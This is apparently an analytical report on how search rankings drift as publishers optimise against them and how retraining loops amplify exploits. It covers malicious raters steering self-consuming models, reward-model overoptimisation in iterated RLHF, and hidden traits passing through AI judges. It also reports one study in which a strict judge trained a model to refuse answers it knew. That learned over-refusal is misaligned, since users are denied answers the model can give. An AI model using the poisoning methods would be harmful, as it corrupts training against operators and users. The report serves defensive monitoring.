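Matching the winners' profile was a poor guide to quality even before anyone adapted. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, the average starting correlation of 0.12 means that the document closer to the profile was also the better of two about 54% of the time. By round 20, the average correlation was 0.05, or about 52%. Even for web questions, which had the strongest correlation, the figure fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment therefore doesn't show a ranking losing a strong link to quality.

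The correlation also concerns the five-feature profile, not the ranking itself. Some of the fall follows from the study's design, because giving poor documents the features of winning ones makes those features less informative about quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and real publishers would probably cause it too. But the researchers did not publish the correlation between a document's actual rank and its quality, which matters more to an operator. A ranker might still identify the better documents by features outside the five.

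The gap also did not keep widening. Based on the published averages, the mean fall in correlation was 0.054 after five rounds, 0.068 after ten, 0.050 after fifteen and 0.068 after twenty. In news, the correlation was higher at round 15 than at the start. This looks more like an early drop followed by noise than a steady decline.

The measurements are quite noisy. Before any rewriting, debates started at 0.104 in the main experiment, 0.050 in a variant that changed how many documents took part, and 0.009 in a control experiment. The gap between these starting points is larger than the fall the researchers measured for debates. The starting documents also differed slightly in similarity, so the runs probably sampled different queries. Still, if chance alone decided the direction of each change, all six domains would fall only about once in 64 attempts.

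Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they froze the documents and kept ranking them. Similarity necessarily stayed the same, but they did not report the correlation with quality, which would have shown how much it varies when the documents don't change. In the second, more useful control, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote documents towards random targets instead of the winners' features. The correlation changed by +0.001 for shop products, +0.014 for debates and −0.036 for news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This supports the view that imitating winners lowers the correlation more than rewriting in general does. The debates comparison adds little, though, because the correlation there started at only 0.009.

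Three people also rated 60 of the documents. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the AI judge's, which is high enough to treat the judge as a rough measure of quality. Sixty documents are too few to confirm a change of 0.07 in a correlation. The direction of the result is probably right, but the effect is small in this simulation and its size is uncertain.

### When competition settles and when it cycles

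The simulated writers edited their documents without considering what rivals would do next. Researchers who study competitive search, where publishers change their pages in response to rankings, have modelled rivals who react to one another.

In *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023), each publisher has a preferred page, and its payoff is its chance of ranking first minus a penalty for moving away from that page. Suppose two publishers both prefer a page at position 0, while users most want a page at position 1. First place is worth 1, and the penalty for moving a page to position x is 0.8 × x². The search engine always puts the page nearest to 1 on top.

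A publisher at 0.5 wins at a cost of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.8. Its rival then moves to 0.6, at a cost of about 0.29, and takes the lead. The two keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1, where its payoff is still 0.2. The other can now only tie, which would bring half the prize at a cost of 0.8, so it returns to 0. The winner can then stay ahead with a less expensive page, so it drops almost to 0 as well. The loser overtakes it at little cost, and the race starts again.

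Most of the simulated competitions under this winner-takes-all rule cycled this way. Users got excellent pages at the end of each race and poor ones after each retreat. The two publishers in the example would settle if the full move reduced a publisher's payoff by only 0.4, because each would then net 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from a tie at position 1, and neither would gain by leaving.

The search engine can also stop the cycle by giving more than one page a chance of ranking first. Under a linear rule, a page's chance rises in proportion to its lead in relevance over its rivals. Each publisher then has one best page whatever the others do, and Madmon and colleagues prove that the competition always settles. In the example, both publishers would stop at about 0.38, but users would never get the page they most want.

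A softmax rule gives more relevant pages a much higher chance of first place without guaranteeing it. It settled in all the main simulations, although the researchers also constructed a case in which it can cycle. When it favored relevance strongly enough, it gave users better results on average than always choosing the most relevant page, because it avoided the slumps.

These results come from a simple model in which publishers know the ranking rule and care only about first place, and most of the simulations had just two publishers. The model also assumes that the search engine measures relevance correctly. If the scorer over-rewards statistics, a stable competition will settle on pages with too many statistics, so a stable ranking doesn't prove that the top pages are good.

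### Copying and the loss of variety

Real publishers rarely know the ranking rule, but they can see past winners, so copying them is sensible. *Competitive Retrieval*, a 2024 paper, describes earlier theory in which copying the previous winner is an equilibrium for publishers who want to limit how badly they could regret their choice.

Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, explain how this can harm users even if every edit is legitimate. Suppose one page covers a common topic, A, and is the only page on the web to cover topic B. Its publisher deletes the material on B so that the page will be more focused and rank higher for A. The results for A may improve slightly, but nobody can find anything about B any more. A check of how well the top results answer popular queries would miss this loss.

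Students in contests have shown the same tendency to copy winners and reduce variety, and language models may do so more. In *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), small models competed as publishers for 30 rounds and reduced the variety of content more than students had. The comparison is rough, since the students' contest lasted only seven rounds. The choice of language model affected the course of the competition more than the choice of ranker did, so an operator may have limited control over how alike the pages become.

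Documents barely became more alike in Gao and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because the simulated writer received target levels for five features and never saw the winning text. The models in the publishing contests could read their rivals' pages, as real publishers can, so the simulation may understate copying.

A search engine can reward variety, for example by lowering pages that repeat what a higher result already covers. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that two common ways of doing this can leave publishers with no stable outcome, because each keeps changing its content to differ from the others'. The paper proposes ranking rules that reward variety and guarantee a stable outcome. The proof assumes that publishers know the rule, so an operator would still need to watch what real publishers do.

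### When optimisers cancel one another out

If every seller pads its listing equally, the ranking may end up unchanged. Puerto and colleagues applied the same rewriting method to more and more competing documents and found that the average gain per adopter shrank towards zero. At full adoption, this follows largely from arithmetic, because one document can rise only if another falls.

The average leaves out how much writers lose by not optimising, and that loss grows as more of their competitors optimise. Suppose ten pages compete, and a rewrite lifts a page above every page that lacks it. If one writer uses the rewrite, their page rises 4.5 places on average. If nine use it, each of their pages rises only half a place on average, and the one page without the rewrite drops an average of 4.5 places to the bottom.

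Tests with language models show a milder version of this. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), where competitors also rewrote their pages, one model gave an unedited page a visibility score of 18.0 and a page with more fluent prose 20.8. Once 80% of competitors had optimised, a page optimised with a single strategy was less visible than an unedited page had been when nobody optimised. Its publisher has gained nothing overall but would do worse by stopping.

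The effects also don't fully cancel when a method helps some pages more than others, as added citations did in the original study of generative engine optimisation. Operators should therefore test how a ranker behaves at several levels of adoption as writers adapt. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests testing at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measuring the edited pages separately from the pages they displace.

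### Search indexes that fill with AI-written text

Content can also change because publishers add new pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a search engine that favours well-linked sites will probably have a smaller share of these pages in its results than in its index.

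A ranker can also increase the share. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 queries and added one AI-written article per query in each of 20 rounds. A language model wrote each article by combining several of the original pages and adding keywords to help it rank. The table shows the results for BM25, a traditional keyword ranker, and a small language model used as a ranker.

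| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

The sources changed almost completely while the accuracy of the answers stayed about the same, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

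Preferring the AI-written articles may have been reasonable, because 67% of them were factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. But they contained little that wasn't in the original pages. If the original publishers lose their readers and stop updating, AI writers will have nothing new to combine, and accuracy could fall. The simulation kept every original page, so it couldn't test this.

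The researchers also tested AI-written articles with deliberately altered facts. When these made up half of the pages, BM25 gave them 24% of the top-ten places, while the language model excluded nearly all of them. The model that wrote the final answers rarely cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 66.8%.

Some rankers may favour AI-written text for less defensible reasons. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to superficial features that helped predict which passages people had marked as relevant in the training data.

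### What to track each quarter

An operator can look for drift by sampling real users' queries every quarter and recording the measures below. Each measure can also change for reasons other than drift, which the operator should rule out.

| Measure | Sign of drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often people prefer the higher-ranked of two pages for the same query | Falls | Harder queries or different raters |
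| Length, statistics and other features of top-ranked pages | Rise while judged quality does not | Users want more detail |
| Rank of pages whose text has not changed | Falls, though people still prefer them to the pages now above them | Chance, if the sample is small |
| Queries with no good result, and near-copies in the top ten | Increase | New subjects that few people have covered |
| AI-written share of the index, the top ten and the cited pages | Grows faster in the top ten than in the index | The AI-written pages are better |
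| How often first place changes hands | Increases after trivial edits | Real changes in prices or news |

The preference test matters most, and the people doing it should not see the ranks. An operator would need about 2,400 pairs each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 57% to 53%, as in the web questions above, and about 1,250 to detect a fall from 75% to 70%. An AI judge from a different developer can handle most of the pairs, but people need to check a random sample every quarter because publishers may learn to please that judge too.

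The operator should also keep a frozen copy of old queries and pages and rank them again each quarter. If the results change, somebody has altered the model, the prompt or the software. If they stay the same while the preference test on live pages gets worse, the cause is probably a change in the content or the queries. Running the old queries on live pages helps show which. The frozen copy can't reveal drift by itself, because its pages don't change as writers adapt.

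The operator should correct the AI-written share for the detector's errors before recording it. Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI-written text, to help estimate how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. An operator with archived pages can do the same. If a detector flags 2% of the old pages, 80% of AI-written pages and 20% of the current index, the true share is about (20 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 23%.

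Spreading the sample over the whole quarter is better than taking it all on one day. If publishers repeatedly compete harder for rankings and then ease off, one quarter's sampling day may fall at the top of a cycle and the next quarter's at the bottom, which would look like a collapse in quality.

People outside Google can also check, in part, whether its rankings drift from quality. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and saved the answers, the cited pages and the ordinary search results. A regulator or a group of publishers could repeat this every quarter and have people judge the pages, but without access to Google's systems they couldn't tell whether a change came from the ranker or the web.

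## Whether exploitation grows when models are retrained

The simulated writers in CHASE adapted to a ranker that never changed. Real operators keep retraining their models, often on data that earlier models produced or influenced, which creates a *retraining loop*. In the simplest version, a model produces outputs, users pick their favorites, and the next model trains on those. The image generator Midjourney has supplied data for such a loop. It shows four images per request, and users choose one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images for training other models.

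An outside optimiser can join this loop by picking bait, meaning output that serves the optimiser and not other users. People who worry about the result may mean that the exploit will *persist* in the next model, *grow* more common with each round, or *spread* to other models or subjects. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a planted habit could stay at 3% of a model's answers for years without growing or spreading.

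### When every user is honest

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when all the users pick sincerely. Each output has a weight, and a user's chance of picking it is its weight divided by the total weight of the outputs on display. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options, with the weight equal to exp(score). If users choose from a large number of outputs, each kind of output changes as follows:

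new share = old share × weight / average weight

Suppose users give good output a weight of 2 and bait a weight of 1, and the model starts with equal amounts of both. Each round of retraining doubles the ratio of good output to bait, so bait falls from 50% to 33% of output after one round and to about one output in a thousand after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises in every round until only the outputs with the highest weight remain. They also found that t rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a drift penalty of strength 1/t, so each further round has the same effect as weakening that penalty. RLHF is the usual way to train a language model against a reward model, but here nobody has built one.

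This helps only if users' picks reflect quality. If honest users give flattering answers a weight of 1.1 and plain ones a weight of 1, flattery rises from 5% of answers to 12% after ten rounds and 86% after fifty. The loop also reduces variety. In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. A program picked the generated images that a classifier was most confident about, regardless of class, for retraining. The mix of classes became more and more uneven. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

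### When some users are malicious

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added malicious users to the loop. Let φ be their share of all users, h the weight that honest users give an output, and m the weight that malicious users give it. With many outputs to choose from, the rule becomes:

new share = old share × [(1 − φ) × h / average h + φ × m / average m]

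Keep the honest weights of 2 for good output and 1 for bait, and let malicious users give good output a weight of 1 and bait a weight of 4. Suppose 20% of users are malicious and 5% of the output is bait. The average honest weight is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, and the average malicious weight is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. The new share of bait is:

0.05 × [0.8 × 1 / 1.95 + 0.2 × 4 / 1.15] = 0.055

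Bait has grown from 5% to 5.5%. Repeating the calculation gives the figures below.

| Malicious users | Bait at start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 5.5% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 10.0% | 70.4% | 83.3% |
| 60% | 5% | 11.5% | 85.7% | 100% |

In the middle two rows, exploitation builds up and then levels off. When bait is rare, malicious users concentrate their picks on the few examples they see, so each one gets a large boost. As bait becomes common, they spread their picks over more of it and the boost shrinks. Meanwhile, honest users concentrate their picks on good output as it becomes scarcer.

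With these weights, bait settles at (7φ − 1) / 3 of the output. It disappears if fewer than about 14% of users are malicious and makes up all of the output if more than about 57% are. Other weights would give other thresholds, so an operator shouldn't treat 14% as a safe level. A one-round test can also mislead, as the table shows. With 20% malicious users, the first round adds half a percentage point of bait, which an operator could easily mistake for noise, but bait eventually reaches more than two and a half times its starting share.

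### Why it matters what malicious users like

Wei and Zhang found that the outcome depends on the covariance between the two sets of weights. Covariance is positive if malicious users tend to favour the same outputs as honest users, and negative if they tend to favour the opposite ones. Multiplying the update rule by h and averaging over all outputs gives the change in the average honest weight in one round:

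(1 − φ) × variance of h / average h + φ × covariance of h and m / average m

The first term, the improvement from honest picking, is never negative. So if the covariance is zero or positive in every round, the average honest weight keeps rising, and Wei and Zhang conclude that the model still converges on what honest users like best. If the covariance is negative, the second term counteracts this improvement, and the average may fall or fluctuate. In the example with 20% malicious users, bait settles at 13.3% because at that share honest users add 0.05 to the average each round and malicious users subtract 0.05.

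Careless users do much less damage than hostile ones. Someone who clicks at random gives every output the same weight, so the covariance is zero and the clicks slow the improvement without reversing it.

Zero covariance is more dangerous when malicious users want something that honest users don't care about. Suppose some answers mention a brand of kettle. Honest users like these answers exactly as much as the others, while malicious users give them a weight of 4 instead of 1. No users favor answers without the mentions, so under the same rule the mentions eventually spread to almost all answers, however few malicious users there are. With 20% malicious users, the mentions grow from 1% of answers to more than half in 13 rounds. With 1%, this takes more than 200 rounds, which is probably too slow to matter. Honest users' satisfaction never falls, so an operator who tracked only that would not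 notice. In practice, honest users would probably start to mind if every answer mentioned the brand.

### Why real data is not enough

Developers often mix real data into each round to keep a retraining loop stable. Wei and Zhang proved a minimum for the average honest weight in this case. In the long run, it is at least the average for the real data plus

φ × (1 + λ) × the lowest covariance in any round

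where λ is the amount of picked output for each unit of real data. If that covariance is negative, the guaranteed minimum is below the level of the real data. This doesn't prove that the model will get worse, only that adding real data no longer guarantees an improvement.

In the two-type example, suppose half of the users are malicious and half of every training set is real data, 5% of which is bait. Bait then settles at 14.7%, compared with 83.3% without real data. That is still about three times the share in the real data, and with only honest users bait would settle at 3.4%. The example assumes that the real data doesn't change, but if it comes from the web, outsiders can add bait there too.

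Wei and Zhang tested their theory on image generators. Their simulated users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, from airplanes (score 10) to trucks (score 1). In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and 25,000 were selected to train the next version. The researchers then reversed 20% of the preference labels, either at random or by choosing those whose reversal would do the most harm.

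With honest labels, the generator produced more and more airplanes. With random reversals, it still produced a reasonable share of the two favourite classes, but the average score fluctuated and results varied considerably between runs. With chosen reversals, it ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least.

The damage built up over time. After one round, the average score was 6.4 with honest labels and about 5.5 with chosen reversals. An even mix of the ten classes would also score 5.5, so the first round of manipulation did little more than cancel the improvement. The score then kept falling in later rounds, and it also fell steadily in a version with 100 classes. Image quality hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that would have missed the problem. Mixing in real photographs moved the classes towards their proportions in the real data but not towards what users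 preferred.

A 20% share of malicious labels did far more harm here than 20% of malicious users do in the two-type example, probably because a reward model trained on the labels selected the images. One reversed label could therefore affect many images that nobody had rated. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew what honest users liked and could choose which labels to reverse. The experiments don't show how many malicious raters it would take to steer a chatbot with millions of users.

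### Several models that share data

Models also train on one another's output, for example when developers collect AI-written text from the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studied two models that do this. It proved that the pair settles into a stable state if each training round contains enough real data. The difference between this state and the result of training on real data alone grows at most in proportion to the share of synthetic data.

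In this setting, training on more human-picked images can make a model worse, even if no user is malicious. The researchers trained two image generators, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. They then added 2,000 human-picked images to the 8,000 that the warm model used in each round. When at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic data came from the cool model, the added images improved its output by its own users' standards. When the cool model supplied more, they made the output worse, because more of the added images then reflected the other users' taste.

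Under the theory, even picks that point a model in the right direction can harm it because of how the other model reacts. The worked example is unconvincing because, with the numbers it uses, repeated training would move the two models away from the stable state it describes. A simulation that did settle gives better support for a related effect. Extra picks for one model helped both models when they influenced each other weakly, but harmed the second model when the influence was strong.

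The evidence from text is thin. Researchers trained one small language model to summarise articles and another to paraphrase short passages, each using only the other's data. Each model's performance on its own task barely changed. In theory, outsiders could influence a model they can't reach directly if they manipulated another model whose output it trains on, but neither experiment included anyone trying to do this.

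### Users whose tastes change

The theory so far assumes that users' preferences stay fixed, but people may come to like what a model keeps showing them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this effect by moving users' preferences slightly towards the model's average output after each round. They proved that, without real data, any output can win permanently if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. An outside optimiser could therefore create such a lead and then stop, and honest users would keep the exploit going.

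In a CIFAR-10 test with simulated users, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users started out preferring airplanes. When they started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. This doesn't show that changing tastes made much difference, because the users' initial preference for one class was strong, and Ferbach and colleagues had already shown that a fixed preference can have the same effect. Varying how quickly tastes changed mostly affected the tastes themselves, and one class took over in every case.

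When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points. The researchers also proved that enough real data always leads to a single outcome. However, at the settings in the main experiment, the proof applies only if picked images make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, so the evidence that 90% is enough comes from the experiment. The researchers note that their limits assume the worst case.

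A developer who chooses real data carefully may need less of it. Another test aimed to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output. This failed when an even mix of real photographs made up half of the training data, but succeeded when a mix weighted towards the four classes made up only a third. An operator who knows which kinds of content are at risk could likewise weight the real data towards them.

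### Retraining the reward model

A developer can also use the loop to correct mistakes, by collecting new preference labels on the current model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. A large reward model supplied the labels in place of human judges, as in the original study of over-optimisation, so the experiment included no dishonest labels.

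Retraining mostly worked. In the first round, strong optimisation pushed the large model's score below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even when the language model had moved just as far from its starting point. The gains were small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained however the researchers set up the training. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

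The language model was harder to repair than the reward model. Results were most reliable when the researchers restarted the language model from its original version in every round. In one setup, they carried it over from the previous round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds even though the reward model had improved. An exploit can therefore persist in a language model after the developer has fixed the reward model that caused it.

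*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can make a reward model's errors worse. The language model's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, but ordinary training doesn't account for this and steers the language model towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Feedback on the resulting answers can then reinforce the same errors. In a simple simulation where a small reward model learned from only the 50 most recent outputs, the system first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it. A larger reward model did substantially better.

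Their test on a real language model was less direct. They trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds, once in the ordinary way and once with each of two versions of a correction for this effect. An AI judge then compared each corrected model's answers to 817 questions with the ordinary model's. The version a developer could use in practice won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. The other version, which also consulted the source of the true preferences, won 440 and lost 256. These results suggest that the correction helps, but they don't show that the ordinary model got worse over the 500 rounds, because neither comparison included the starting model.

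The two studies are compatible. Retraining reduced exploitation when the reward model learned from all past comparisons, but not when a small reward model saw only recent outputs. An operator should therefore keep old comparisons and use a reward model large enough to learn from them. Neither study included malicious raters, so it isn't known whether repeated retraining would remove a planted preference or strengthen it.

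### What a judge passes on to the model it trains

Developers increasingly use AI judges to supply the reward in training, so a judge's mistakes can spread to other models. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this in 814 training runs. They trained language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored half a point.

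When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A judge's tendency to reject answers across a whole category of questions spread much further. The training set included 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training had not erased most of the answers.

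To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions. In one test, Llama refused 5% of the other questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. The trained models could also be more extreme than their judges. Llama refused most of the former-state questions on which its own judge would have accepted an answer. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges all had the same doubt. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem either, so an operator would have to check each category separately.

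When a judge rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that a trick tied to one page or claim will probably affect only answers about that page or claim, while a preference for a format or type of source could affect answers on many subjects. No outsider took part in these experiments, but outsiders who can influence a judge's verdicts on a small category might have a large effect on the models it trains.

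Preferences can also spread through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could change another model's behaviour just by stating which of two answers was better. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits, such as a fondness for elephants, can pass through a judge's scores. The judge in that paper's basic setup was a version of the model being trained, which may make transfer easier. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that models trained on a teacher model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up its values, although the data contained no questions about opinions. An operator who buys training data from another AI company may therefore acquire that company's biases without seeing any sign of them in the text.

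### What has happened in deployed systems

The evidence for the three claims differs in kind, and the evidence from deployed systems is the weakest.

| Claim | Proved in simplified models | Simulated or tested in experiments | Observed in deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit persists | Yes, if enough malicious users keep picking it | Yes, some over-optimisation remained after four rounds of honest retraining | Yes for an accidental habit, but no known case caused by outsiders |
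| The exploit grows | Yes, under some preferences, though it may level off | Yes, in image generators with 20% of labels reversed | Yes for the same habit, but no known case caused by outsiders |
| The exploit spreads to other models | Partly, since picks for one model can change another | Yes for preferences passed on by judges and teacher models | Yes, to later models from the same company, but no known case between companies |

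OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models accidentally developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit began with GPT-5.1 and became more noticeable with each generation. One cause was the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which OpenAI had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Gizmodo reports that one reward signal scored answers with these words above similar answers without them, and that the habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also reused some of its models' own answers as training examples, which gave the habit another way to spread.

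The spread of goblins in model answers is the clearest public example of a retraining loop amplifying an over-rewarded feature. It involved a mistake by the developer, not outside manipulation, but a feature that outsiders got rewarded could spread in the same way. The problem went unnoticed for a while because a single goblin in an answer was harmless.

Operators can catch such growth earlier by giving every new version of a model the same prompts and counting suspicious features in the answers. In the kettle example with 20% malicious users, mentions rise from 1.0% to 1.6%, 2.5% and 3.8% in the first three rounds. Each figure is low, but a feature that grows by more than half in every round is worth investigating long before it becomes common.
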